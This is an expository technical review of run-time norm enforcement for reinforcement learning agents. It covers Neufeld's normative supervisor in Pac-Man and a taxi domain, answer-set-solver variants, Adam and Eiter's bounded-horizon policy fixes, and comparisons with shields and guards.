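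At every time step, a part of the agent called the localization module works out which state the agent is in and which actions are possible there. In an ordinary agent, this information goes straight to the policy. In the supervised agent, it goes to the supervisor first. For Pac-Man it consists of his position, the positions of the ghosts, whether they are scared, and the directions that no wall blocks. The supervisor then works in four steps:

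1. A translator turns the state into a list of facts.
2. A second translator turns the norms into rules and adds the rules that connect them to the current positions.
3. The theorem prover, SPINdle, derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor drops the forbidden actions, and the policy picks the one with the highest Q-value from those that remain.

Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, writes the resulting policy as

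π_N(s) = argmax Q(s, a), with a ranging over A_N(s)

where N is the set of norms. A_N(s) contains the compliant actions in state s if there are any, and otherwise the least bad ones. The function Q is the same as before, so a new norm changes the agent's behaviour without any retraining.

The supervisor uses only the agent's current observations and a few rules of the game, with no model of how the environment might develop. This is the main difference from shielding, an established technique for keeping reinforcement learning agents out of unsafe states. Designers compute a shield before the agent starts, from a model of the agent and its surroundings. The supervisor checks compliance afresh at each step, so an operator can change the norms while the agent is running. The disadvantage, which Neufeld acknowledges, is that the supervisor can only prevent actions that are immediately problematic.

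Shields also tend to use linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing whole runs, as in "the agent never enters a dangerous area". A run either satisfies an LTL formula or it doesn't, which is a problem for contrary-to-duty obligations, the norms that apply once another norm has been violated. Neufeld shows this with a merchant who must stay out of areas where bandits attack, and must negotiate if he enters one. An LTL formula for full compliance keeps the merchant near his home, because he cannot leave without passing through danger. A formula for the second norm alone lets him leave, but his best route leads through both dangerous areas, including one he could have avoided. (Neufeld worked this example out by hand and did not run it.) A logic made for norms can represent the behavior in which the merchant enters danger only when he has to and negotiates when he does.

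### Strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters

The small set of Pac-Man rules below shows how strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters work together in defeasible deontic logic. It combines two of the norm sets from the 2022 article by Neufeld and colleagues. The rules apply when Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a ghost is at (2,5), two cells to the north.

```
range:    pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5)         →C  inNorthRange
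vegan:                                    ⇒O  ¬eat
north:    scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat)   ⇒O  ¬North
nothing:  violated                        ⇝O  eat
```

The conditions are to the left of the arrow and the conclusion is to the right. C marks a rule about what counts as what, and its conclusion is a fact. O marks a rule whose conclusion is an obligation.

The `range` rule is strict, written with the arrow →, which means its conclusion always follows when its conditions hold. A ghost is in Pac-Man's north range if it is at most one step from the cell north of him, because both could then end up in that cell. Pac-Man cannot know which way the ghost will turn, so Neufeld and colleagues cautiously count any move that could lead to eating a ghost as a violation.

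`vegan` and `north` are defeasible rules, written with the arrow ⇒, which means their conclusions hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. `vegan` has no conditions, so by default Pac-Man must not eat the ghost. Under `north`, if eating the ghost is forbidden and the ghost is scared and in range, then going north is forbidden too.

`nothing` is a defeater, written with the arrow ⇝. The fact `violated` records that Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost in the game. When this fact is present, the defeater blocks `vegan`, so eating ghosts becomes permitted but not obligatory.

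To establish a conclusion, SPINdle first looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule for the opposite conclusion. Each of these must fail, either because its conditions don't hold or because a stronger rule overrides it. A separate list, called the superiority relation, defines which rules are stronger than which others.

Suppose the ghost is scared and Pac-Man has not yet eaten a ghost. `range` yields `inNorthRange`. `vegan` yields O(¬eat), since the only rule against it is `nothing`, whose condition is false. All the conditions of `north` are then met, so it yields O(¬North). No rule concerns the other three directions or stopping, so these are weakly permitted and the policy may choose among them. If Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, `nothing` applies and no other rule overrides it. SPINdle then cannot derive O(¬eat), so `north` lacks one of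 its conditions and Pac-Man may go north. If `vegan` were a strict rule, the defeater `nothing` would have no effect.

A set of rules for the whole maze would need a version of `range` for every pair of positions. The supervisor avoids this by generating only the versions that fit the current state. In the vegan tests, the theory that SPINdle received rarely had more than 50 rules, and the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most.

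The rule `north` is written in reverse, from the forbidden result to the forbidden move. A more natural rule would be "going north counts as eating the ghost", but Neufeld points out that the logic does not derive O(¬North) from this rule and the ban on eating, so the supervisor would let the move through. Whoever writes the norms must therefore reverse each such rule and write one version for each of Pac-Man's five actions. Neufeld later added a second way of checking that doesn't need reversed rules. It assumes that the agent takes a certain action and tests whether any obligation would then be unfulfilled. This handles a wider range of norms, but it usually requires several runs of the prover per state, whereas the first method requires only one as long as some action complies.

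### The lesser evil

If the rules forbid every possible action, the supervisor has to rank the violations. For each action a, it adds the obligation O(a) to the theory as a fact and runs SPINdle again. The added fact defeats every rule that would forbid a. The supervisor ignores the conclusions this time and reads the prover's log, which records for each rule whether SPINdle applied it, defeated it or discarded it because its conditions did not hold. The score is

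score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The actions with the highest score go to the policy, which selects the one it ranks highest. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between the commands of the Vedas. Under his principle, the norm that conflicts with the fewest others takes precedence.

In one state from Neufeld and colleagues' logs, a scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man and another is just around the corner to the northwest. He can go east, go west or stop, and each might lead to eating a ghost, so the vegan norm does not favour any of them. Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation, modelled on the gentle murder paradox, that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. Moving east or west now breaks two norms and stopping breaks only one, so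 the supervisor recommends stopping.

Breaking a trivial rule counts as much in the score as breaking a grave one, and someone who splits a norm into two rules unintentionally doubles its influence. Weak constraints with levels and weights allow finer distinctions. The ranking also takes more time, 45.6 milliseconds on average, because the prover runs once for each action. This hardly matters in Pac-Man, where states that need the ranking are rare.

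### Pac-Man with and without the supervisor

Neufeld and colleagues trained their agent on 250 games and tested it on 1000. Without a supervisor, it won 90.9% of the games with an average score of 1607.6 and ate 0.87 ghosts of each colour per game. Under the vegan norm, it won 90.7%, scored 1209.86 on average, and ate 0.023 blue and 0.02 orange ghosts per game. The total number of ghosts eaten fell from about 1740 to 43, while the win rate barely changed. The average score fell by about 400 points, roughly as expected, since ghosts are worth 200 points each and the agent had been eating nearly two per game.

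Neufeld and colleagues also trained a second policy, which could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and so learned to avoid them all. With no supervisor, it won 90.5% of its games, scored 1208.11 and ate 67 ghosts in 1000 games. In this game, then, a policy that cannot tell the ghosts apart does nearly as well as a supervised policy that learned to hunt them. The advantage of the supervisor is that it gets this result from a policy already trained to hunt ghosts.

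With the defeater from the rule set above, the norm becomes "don't eat ghosts, but once you have eaten one you may eat any". Under this norm, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts in 1000 games. Under a stricter variant, which afterwards permitted only ghosts of the colour he had already eaten, he committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. The permission is meant to allow some extra ghosts, but violations were also unexpectedly higher than under the plain vegan norm, where he ate 43 ghosts and so committed at most 43 violations. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the agent earning points for permitted ghosts during learning, which led it into more situations where it could not avoid eating one. They suggest withholding the reward for anything that results from a violation. Their explanation is plausible, though a difference between 43 and 55 violations in 1000 games could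 also be chance.

### Replacing SPINdle with an answer set solver

Hatschka and colleagues kept the supervisor's software and its interface to the game, but replaced SPINdle with the answer set solver DLV and their own encoding of norms. Pac-Man can only eat a scared ghost on his next move if it is one or two steps away. This leaves three possible positions for the ghost: next to him, two cells away in a straight line, or diagonally across a corner. They encoded which moves are forbidden for each position, and also forbade stopping if a ghost could run into him. As before, they trained the agent on 250 games and tested it on 1000, always with the same starting position.

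| Norms | Reasoner | Games won | Average score (highest) | Ghosts eaten per game, blue / orange | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | SPINdle | 90.7% | 1209.86 (1708) | 0.023 / 0.02 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | DLV | 91.2% | 1217 (1538) | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | SPINdle | 94.01% | 1413.80 (1742) | 0.01 / 0.79 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | DLV | 90.6% | 1366 (1751) | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |
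| Weak vegan | DLV | 89.9% | 1204 (1731) | 0.002 / 0.043 | 6.7 s |

SPINdle and DLV differed most clearly in speed, with SPINdle taking about 50% longer under both sets of norms. The times are presumably for a whole game, since a single call to SPINdle took about a millisecond in the earlier tests.

For the vegan norm, Hatschka and colleagues also report a better average score, more wins (912 against 907) and fewer ghosts eaten (31 against 43), over 1000 games each. One could expect differences this small between two runs of the same program.

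In the vegetarian rows, the agent with DLV won fewer games and scored less than the agent with SPINdle, but this gap may only reflect which SPINdle test was used for comparison. Hatschka and colleagues think the gap probably arises because their version of Pac-Man loses a game rather than eat a forbidden ghost. However, the SPINdle figures, 94% and 1413.8, match a preliminary test in which Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent on only 100 games and tested it on another 100. When they repeated the test with 250 training games and 1000 test games, the agent won 89.3% and scored 1343.8 on average. DLV is slightly ahead of these figures in both wins and score. The longer test also changes the comparison of blue ghosts eaten, which Hatschka and colleagues give as 0.01 per game for SPINdle and 0.001 for DLV. The SPINdle agent ate none in that test, while the DLV agent ate one.

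The last row of the table shows the results for the weak vegan norms, which give priority to protecting the blue ghost. As intended, Pac-Man ate fewer blue ghosts, 2 in 1000 games compared with 13 under the plain vegan norm, but it ate 43 orange ghosts compared with 18. Hatschka and colleagues attribute the lower average score to the requirement that Pac-Man stop after eating a ghost. The additional norms did not noticeably slow the solver.

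### Counting violations and explaining the choice

The *normative narrator* of Neufeld and van Berkel is a supervisor that can also explain its decisions. It uses deolingo, the solver for deontic answer set programs, and checks each action separately. A component called the labeller lists what would be true if the agent took action a in the current state, for example that it is raining or that the taxi is heading towards the shelter. The narrator combines this list with general knowledge about the environment and with the norms, and deolingo computes an answer set Ans(a). The narrator then counts the violations in it:

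Viol(a) = |{p : O(p) ∈ Ans(a), p ∉ Ans(a)}| + |{p : F(p) ∈ Ans(a), p ∈ Ans(a)}|

The first part is the number of obligations that action a leaves unfulfilled, and the second is the number of prohibitions it breaks. The narrator keeps the actions for which the total is lowest and hands them to the policy. This does away with the separate procedure for the lesser evil. If some action complies with every norm, the lowest total is 0, and if none does, the same formula finds the actions with the fewest violations. (The narrator can also be active during training, when it punishes the agent for choosing other actions.)

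Like the score in the original supervisor, this count weights every norm equally. The narrator therefore has an optional second stage for ties. Each norm promotes a value, and the user ranks the values. When several actions tie for the lowest count and that count is at least 1, the narrator gives priority to those that violate no norm promoting the highest-ranked value. In the taxi example, the two norms about safe places promote Safety, the two about the passenger's destination promote Duty, and Safety ranks above Duty. Because the ranking only breaks ties, an action that violates one Safety norm is still preferred to one that violates two Duty norms.

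For the explanations, Neufeld and van Berkel assume that people who ask why an agent did something usually want to know why it didn't do something else. In their scenario, a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel during a hurricane. The taxi goes west instead, and the passenger demands an explanation. The narrator's answer has two tiers:

- The first tier gives the reasons for and against each action. It lists the plain facts (going west takes the taxi towards the shelter), the facts that follow from definitions (the hurricane is an emergency), the obligations in force, and the number of violations, which is 3 for west.
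- The second tier explains why the reasons for west prevail. It contains a trace, in English sentences, of the norms that each action fulfils or breaks. If values had to decide, it also contains the comparison of values: east promotes Duty but opposes Safety, west does the reverse, and Safety ranks higher.

Going west and going east each violate three norms. In both cases, the taxi is not yet at a safe place and not at the destination. The third violation is that it isn't heading towards the destination if it goes west, or towards safety if it goes east. Since the counts are equal, the choice depends on the values.

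This tie exists only because Neufeld and van Berkel left out one norm for the demonstration, the permission to be somewhere other than the destination in an emergency. That permission suspends both duties about the destination. With it, going west would break one norm and going east would break two, so counting violations would be enough to choose between them.

An agent may have good reason to break a norm now if this avoids more violations later. The narrator cannot explain such a choice because its explanations cover only the next action. Neufeld and van Berkel name this as a task for future work.

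### A taxi that waits out the storm

Neufeld and van Berkel trained a taxi agent for 2 million steps and tested it over 100 episodes, with and without the narrator. The taxi has to pick up a passenger at one point of a maze and drop them off at another. Rain can turn into a hurricane on the way. Without the narrator, the taxi delivered 98% of its passengers. With it, it delivered 55%. The average number of violations per episode changed as follows:

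| Norm | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| In an emergency, be at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| If not at a safe place when you ought to be, head towards one | 6.97 | 0.0 |
| With a passenger on board, be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| If not at the destination when you ought to be, head towards it | 0.39 | 0.0 |

The narrator eliminated all violations of the two norms about where the taxi is heading. These norms concern the next move, so a filter on that move can enforce them completely. The filter has much less control over whether the taxi is at a safe place or at the destination, because that depends on many earlier moves. Violations of the first norm fell by only a fifth, because a taxi in the open needs time to reach shelter and breaks the norm at each step until it gets there.

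Neufeld and van Berkel attribute the lost deliveries to the time the taxi spends waiting at a safe place, because an episode sometimes ends before the taxi has picked up its passenger or dropped them off. They don't explain why it broke the destination norm more than twice as often, but the way violations are counted could be the reason. The taxi violates that norm at every step outside an emergency when it has a passenger but is not at the destination. Without the narrator, the taxi drives on through the hurricane, and because of the permission, its steps during the storm do not count as violations. With the narrator, it turns off to find shelter and finishes the journey after the storm, when every step counts again. The detour also lengthens the journey. This explanation assumes that at least some hurricanes pass before the episode ends.

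If that is right, the rise is partly due to how the norm is written. A taxi driving to the hotel by the shortest route is not at fault for not being there yet, but each step of the drive counts as a violation. The fall in deliveries is harder to dismiss. The norms require some of it, since a taxi should not carry passengers through a hurricane. But the policy learned to drive without these norms and cannot plan around the storm. A driver who expected to lose time at the shelter might collect the passenger sooner, or choose a shelter on the way.

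### Ghosts that a one-step check cannot save

In two kinds of situation, the supervised agent eats a ghost that the norms protect, even in a game as simple as Pac-Man.

In the first, Pac-Man is trapped, either in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the only way out. Every move is forbidden, and so is stopping, because a ghost might run into him. Neufeld and colleagues found these cases in the reports that the supervisor saves whenever no action complies. Nearly all the violations of the vegan norm involved two ghosts, and the dead end occurred only once in two thousand games. They also argue that no other cases are possible, because two ghosts cannot block three or more open directions. This assumes that each ghost blocks only one direction, which is true in corridors one cell wide. Once Pac-Man is trapped, the supervisor can only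 choose the lesser evil, because the mistake was an earlier move that broke no norm when he made it.

In the second situation, Pac-Man moves onto a power pellet just as a ghost moves onto the same cell. The game makes the ghosts scared as soon as Pac-Man has moved and then determines who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. The rules allowed the move because they forbid only moves that could lead to eating a scared ghost, and the ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose the move. The program by Hatschka and colleagues has the same gap, which shows up when Pac-Man and a ghost approach a pellet at right angles. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that commits to an action it believes to be ethical, then finds that the circumstances have changed.

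One can try to close such gaps by adding norms by hand. For the vegetarian Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues marked the four dangerous places in the maze and forbade him to enter one while a ghost was near it. In a test of 100 games, this reduced the number of blue ghosts he ate from one to none, but the share of games he won fell from 94% to 87%. In the longer test, with a better-trained agent, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts and won about 90% of the games with or without the extra norm. The dead end contains no food, so a well-trained agent has little reason to go there.

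The vegan norm was harder to protect this way. Since Pac-Man can only eat ghosts after eating a power pellet, Neufeld and colleagues forbade him to eat the pellets. He then ate no ghosts in 1000 games, but he won only 13.9% of them, with an average score of 28.36. In principle he could have won every game, because he doesn't need the power pellets to clear the maze. He lost partly because each pellet now acted like a wall, which created four more dead ends where dangerous ghosts could trap him.

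The other, more general reason is that the policy does not account for the supervisor blocking the way. It ranks the move onto the pellet first, the supervisor removes that move, and the next best action may be to stop. At the next time step, Pac-Man is in the same place and the policy produces the same ranking, so he can stand in front of the pellet until a ghost eats him. Each decision is correct under a one-step check, because it is the highest-ranked action that breaks no norm. When Neufeld and colleagues forbade the whole area around each power pellet, which also put some of the food out of reach, Pac-Man lost every game.

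Hand-written norms of this kind also require someone to find every dangerous place in advance, which Neufeld and colleagues concede will not always be possible. Governatori and Rotolo proved in 2008 that an agent can sometimes comply with a set of norms only by preventing a situation from arising, so it must change its plan before anything has gone wrong. Neufeld and colleagues therefore wanted a mechanism for planning ahead but left it for others to build. Adam and Eiter have since built one that looks for violations over several future actions.

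## Correcting a policy over a bounded horizon

Adam and Eiter consider an agent that has just violated a norm Φ. Its policy π does not take Φ into account, so the agent is likely to violate Φ again. They ask whether one can alter π to get a new policy, called a policy fix, under which the agent commits as few further violations as possible and still follows the learned ranking of actions where it can.

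### The definition of a policy fix

The definition needs a price for violations and a way to compare policies. The price is a function p(Φ, s, t′), which gives the penalty for violating Φ in state s at time t′. In Gardener, it could be 1 whenever the agent is on a cell with a plant or a frog, and 0 otherwise. The comparison uses the Q-table: π₁ ⪯ π₂ means that in every state, π₁ picks an action that the table ranks at least as high as the one π₂ picks. A policy fix at time t is then

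π′ = argmin W(π″), with π″ ranging over all policies and ⪯ breaking ties

where W(π″) is the worst case of π″:

W(π″) = max Σ p(Φ, s_t′, t′), with the sum over all t′ > t and the maximum over all trajectories in Tr(π″, t)

Tr(π″, t) contains every trajectory that can occur if the agent follows π″ from time t. The policy's worst case is the highest total penalty along any of these trajectories. Among the policies with the lowest worst case, the definition selects those closest to the Q-table.

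The sum starts after t, so the violation that prompted the correction no longer counts. Because p depends on the time, an operator can penalize early violations more than late ones, as Adam and Eiter do in their tests. This makes sense if the agent replans as it goes, since it may still avoid a violation several steps ahead.

The relation ⪯ leaves some policies unordered. If one policy picks the higher-ranked action at one junction and another policy does so at the next, neither is closer to the Q-table, and the definition allows both. Adam and Eiter's answer set program makes such policies comparable by adding up preference scores for the actions in a plan.

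Adam and Eiter call a policy fix strict if its worst case is 0. A strict fix exists only where the agent can avoid every further violation. Where it can't, an ordinary policy fix still exists and keeps the damage as low as possible.

A utility-based policy fix weighs violations against reward instead of giving them priority:

π′ = argmax [ r(π″, s_t, t) − W(π″) ]

Here r is the expected reward of π″ from time t onwards. The formula subtracts the worst-case penalty from this average, so a 1% chance of killing a frog incurs the full penalty, whereas a 1% chance of missing the target lowers r by only 1% of the target's reward.

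All of these fixes must bring the agent to its goal, if it has one. A k-policy fix drops this requirement and lets the plan stop after k steps. Adam and Eiter compute it as a sequence of at most k actions. With k = 1, it amounts to the normative supervisor's one-step check.

### Two ways to the target

An invented Gardener board shows how the variants differ. Its ten open cells form a ring around two wall cells. The agent can reach the target in 4 steps in one direction or 6 in the other, and the third cell on the shorter route contains a plant. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the target gives 10, and killing a plant gives −w.

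The short way is worth 10 − 4 − w = 6 − w, and the long way is worth 10 − 6 = 4. A policy fix takes the long way for any w above 0, and the fix is strict because the agent kills nothing. A utility-based fix takes the long way only if w is greater than 2, the total penalty for the two extra steps. The reward for the target doesn't affect this threshold, since the agent collects it either way.

Both results assume that the planner looks at least 6 steps ahead. Suppose that it looks only k steps ahead and counts only the rewards and penalties within those steps:

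| Horizon | Value of the short way | Value of the best plan that spares the plant | The agent kills the plant if |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 6 | 6 − w | 4 | w < 2 |
| k = 4 | 6 − w | −4 | w < 10 |

With k = 4, the short way still reaches the target, but every plan that spares the plant ends before the agent gets there. The detour appears to be 10 worse than the short way when it is really 2 worse, so an agent with w = 5 walks over the plant.

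With k = 2, neither the plant nor the target is within range at the start. Every plan has a value of −2, so the agent follows the Q-table and takes two steps along the short route, right up to the plant. From there, going on has a value of 8 − w and turning back has a value of −2, so an agent with w = 5 again kills the plant. A longer horizon would no longer help at this point, because turning back would take 8 more steps and have a value of 2, while going on has a value of 3.

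A strict fix with k = 2 never kills the plant, but it may never reach the target either. The agent stops in front of the plant and takes one step back. The next step then involves no violation, so the agent follows the ranking and moves forward again. Adam and Eiter discourage such loops by penalizing plans that visit a state twice. This prevents a loop within one plan, but on this board the agent could still take two steps back in one plan and two steps forward in the next. They also add a reward for reaching the target, which helps once the target is within range.

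### Why the horizon has to be short

Computing a policy fix of unlimited length is feasible only for small problems. Adam and Eiter treat it as a special case of conformant planning, the search for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches a goal however the environment behaves. Conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory exponential in the input size.

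The difficulty comes from planning without observation. If n yes-or-no facts describe the environment, there are 2ⁿ possible states. After a few steps the agent could be in any of many states, and the planner has to keep track of the whole set. Recording one such set can take 2ⁿ bits, which is about a trillion for 40 facts. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) compares this with planning for agents that can observe. Planning is hard for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which lies within EXPSPACE, if the agent sees the whole state, and complete for 2-EXP (doubly exponential time) if it sees only part.

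Conformant planning is easier when the plan's length is limited to a polynomial in the size of the problem, but it is still complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For problems in NP, on the first level, one can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the check is itself hard, because a plan must avoid violations under every possible behaviour of the environment. One trajectory with a violation is enough to reject a plan, but accepting it requires ruling out violations in all of them. On open ground, one frog has 4,096 possible sequences of hops over six steps, and two frogs have nearly 17 million between them. A board with only plants has one trajectory per plan, so this difficulty does not arise.

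A polynomial bound is therefore not enough for an agent that has to act in real time. Adam and Eiter also keep k small, using at most 6 in their published tests.

### Planning again along the way

By default, the planner computes a new k-policy fix at every time step. The agent takes only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. To save time, it can instead take the first i actions (i ≤ k) before planning again.

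Replanning less often reduces the lookahead for some actions. In a plan of k steps, the planner compares the consequences of the first action over all k steps, but those of the last action over only one. In general, action j has k − j + 1 steps of lookahead, including its own. An agent that replans every i steps therefore chooses each action with at least k − i + 1 steps of lookahead. For k = 6, this minimum is 5 when i = 2 and 1 when i = 6. In the second case, the last action of every plan gets no more lookahead than the normative supervisor would give it.

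Even with a new plan at every step, a strict fix rules out violations only for the next k steps. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of what can go wrong after that. A system can take one of two branches. One leads to a forbidden state on the third step and has no exits, while the other never leads to a violation. With a lookahead of three steps, the mechanism blocks the bad branch at the start. With a lookahead of two, it lets the system enter that branch, detects the upcoming violation one step later, and blocks the only remaining move, so the system is stuck.

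Adam and Eiter's planner with k = 2 could enter the same branch, since both branches have a penalty of 0 over two steps and it uses the Q-table to choose between them. It would not get stuck there, because a policy fix minimises penalties and always returns some action, but the violation would still happen. The same problem occurs at Pac-Man's dead end.

### A small risk and a certain violation

The worst case W ignores how likely a violation is. Suppose one route in Gardener has a plant three steps away. The other has no plant, but a frog could reach the agent's path at the third step if it hops three times in one particular direction. If the frog hops at random, the chance of this is 1 in 64. Both routes have a worst case of one killing, so the agent takes the one with the higher Q-value. If that is the route with the plant, the agent is certain to kill the plant to save a step or two,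 although the other route is safe more than 98% of the time.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses expected violations instead. In one scenario, a cleaning robot finds broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming it up would damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. At each time step, there is a 0.125 probability that a person walks into the room and gets hurt, which carries a penalty of 40,000. Leaving the glass for one step also breaks the duty to clean, which carries a penalty of 1. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums up the glass.

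A worst-case criterion gives the same answer here, since 40,001 is also more than 200. The two criteria give different answers when the risk is small. If the probability of the person entering were only 0.001, leaving the glass for one step would have an expected cost of 41, and the robot could put off the job. The worst-case cost would still be 40,001.

Using the worst case is reasonable if nobody knows the probabilities or if the harm is so serious that its likelihood hardly matters. It is also the only option in Adam and Eiter's model, because their transition system contains no probabilities.

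Adding probabilities would not solve the problem if norms kept strict priority over reward. An agent that minimised expected violations before considering reward would take any detour, however long, to lower a risk from 1.6% to 1.5%. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes this effect in environments where some risk is unavoidable. The agent may give up its task and all its less important norms to slightly reduce the risk of breaking the most important one. A utility-based fix that used an expected penalty instead of the worst case would avoid both extremes, but the operator would have to supply the probabilities and a penalty for each violation.

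### A plan that cannot react to the frog

The k-policy fix that Adam and Eiter compute is a fixed sequence of actions, so unlike a policy, which is a function of the state, it does not let the agent react to what it observes. The planner may therefore classify a route as dangerous even though it would be safe for an agent that could react.

Suppose the agent is walking north along a corridor towards a single wall cell, which has a path one cell wide all the way around it. A frog is on the far side of the wall. Two steps bring the agent to the near side, and a third takes it round to the west or the east. In three hops, the frog can come round either side and land on the same cell as the agent, so every fixed plan that starts round the wall has a worst case of one killing. But an agent that checks where the frog is after two steps can choose the side away from it and be sure not to meet it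 on the third.

This error is always on the side of caution. A fixed sequence of actions is a special case of a reactive strategy, so if the sequence is safe, a safe strategy exists. A strict fix remains valid for its k steps, but the planner misses some safe routes and may report that a violation is unavoidable when it isn't.

Over a bounded horizon, searching for strategies that react to the frog would be harder than searching for a fixed sequence of actions. The planner would have to establish that there is a first action such that, for every hop of the frog, there is a second action such that, for every further hop, there is a third, and so on. In general this is a problem for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which most complexity theorists believe to be larger than Σ₂ᵖ. A fixed sequence needs only one "there is" followed by one "for every", which a disjunctive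 answer set program can express.

Replanning recovers part of what the fixed sequence loses. In the corridor, the agent can step north, see that the frog has hopped west, and then plan to go east, because the first step is the same for both sides. But the planner chooses that step assuming the agent will learn nothing on the way. If the board also has a long detour without frogs, the planner compares a worst case of one killing at the wall with none on the detour, and may send the agent on the detour at once. The agent then never reaches the place where it would have seen the frog and found a safe way through. Taking several actions before replanning makes this worse, because the agent acts for longer on old observations.

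### Deadlines beyond the horizon

Suppose that the agent in Gardener must water a certain plant by time 10, that the plant is six steps away, and that k = 4. A plan made at time 5 covers the steps up to time 9. Up to this point, no plan contains a violation, and the agent follows the Q-table. At time 6, the deadline comes within the horizon, but the agent has only four steps left and needs six, even if it has not moved any further from the plant.

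The agent can meet such a deadline only if k is at least the number of steps it still needs when the deadline first falls within the horizon. This number may be large, because nothing in the policy stops the agent from walking in the opposite direction before then.

The duty to water the plant falls outside Adam and Eiter's definition, which covers only maintenance norms. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler name this as a limitation of policy fixes. They contrast maintenance obligations with achievement obligations, under which the agent must bring something about before a deadline. A designer can sometimes restate an achievement obligation as a maintenance norm. For example, the norm could require that, until the plant has water, the agent is never further from it than the number of steps left. An agent that strays too far violates this norm immediately, so a horizon of one step is enough on a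 board without frogs. However, as with the norm that a taxi must head towards safety, somebody has to work out the right condition by hand.

Alechina and colleagues show how to compute such conditions when a complete model is available. For a norm that something must always be true, they find the states in which it is false, then work backwards to find every state from which all paths lead to one of those. An enforcer that keeps the system out of all these states needs to look only one step ahead.

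A duty without a deadline is harder still to enforce. If the agent must water the plant at some point, no finite delay is a violation, so no value of k is large enough to detect one. Alechina and colleagues prove that run-time enforcement of such duties cannot in general permit all compliant behaviours and only those. It can force the agent to water the plant within a fixed time, but this excludes agents that would have watered it later.

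### Shields, guards and new policies

Other methods also look more than one step ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before the agent starts. Alechina and colleagues restrict a multi-agent system with guards, and Kasenberg and Scheutz compute a new policy from the norms. These methods differ from the policy fix in what they guarantee and in how much information about the environment they require.

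| Method | Guarantee | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict k-policy fix (Adam and Eiter) | No violation in the next k steps | The possible successors of each state and action |
| Shield (Alshiekh and colleagues) | No violation at any time, with as little interference as possible | A finite abstraction that covers everything the environment can do |
| Guard (Alechina and colleagues) | No violation at any time, if the lookahead is long enough | The complete, finite transition system |
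| New policy (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | The lowest expected cost of violations | All states and actions, with transition probabilities |

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield by combining the safety requirement with the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. The environment chooses what the agent observes next, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if it enters an unsafe state. Solving the game yields the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in this region whatever the environment does.

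Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops a controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. At 95 litres, a planner that looks two seconds ahead would calculate a worst case of 99 litres and permit the opening, and the tank could overflow a second later. A planner with a three-second horizon would catch this, but somebody would have to know that three seconds is enough, which isn't necessary when the game is solved.

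One version of the shield works on an already trained policy. It allows the agent's chosen action if that action is safe, and otherwise picks the first safe one from the agent's ranking, much as a policy fix does. The shield also reacts to each observation, so it would let the agent go round the wall on the side away from the frog. But like the policy fix, it ignores probability, and it blocks any action that could lead out of the winning region, however unlikely that is.

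A shield, where one exists, gives a stronger guarantee than a k-policy fix for any k. But it requires a model of the environment, which can be very large. On a Gardener board of 100 by 100 cells, the agent and one frog can be in up to 100 million joint positions, and each further frog multiplies this by 10,000. A good abstraction may need far fewer states, but someone has to find it, and a new norm requires solving a new game. A planner with a short horizon examines only what can happen in the next few steps. Shields also work only when safety is possible. If Pac-Man is already trapped between two scared ghosts, he is outside the winning region and the shield has no safe action to offer, while a policy fix still identifies the least bad action.

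Alechina and colleagues call their mechanism a guard. It takes the system's history and returns the states that the system may enter next. They call enforcement perfect if the guard permits all compliant behaviours and no others, and they prove that this is possible for safety norms, which forbid something bad from ever happening. For a norm of the form "always p", the lookahead never needs to exceed the number of states, because any infinite compliant run eventually revisits a state. On the board with one frog, that bound would be up to 100 million steps.

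The necessary lookahead is often much shorter. If the system can always stay in its current state, one step suffices for a norm of this form, provided that the system has a compliant way to continue from the start. In Gardener with plants only, the agent can instead step back to the cell it came from, so one step of lookahead is enough to spare every plant forever. A longer horizon mainly helps the agent find a way to the target. Frogs and ghosts remove this safe option because they can come to the agent. Guards also suit such environments poorly because they can block any transition, including a frog's move, which no supervisor of the agent could block. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore regard guards as a method for deterministic models, and add that guards do not deal with conflicts between norms.

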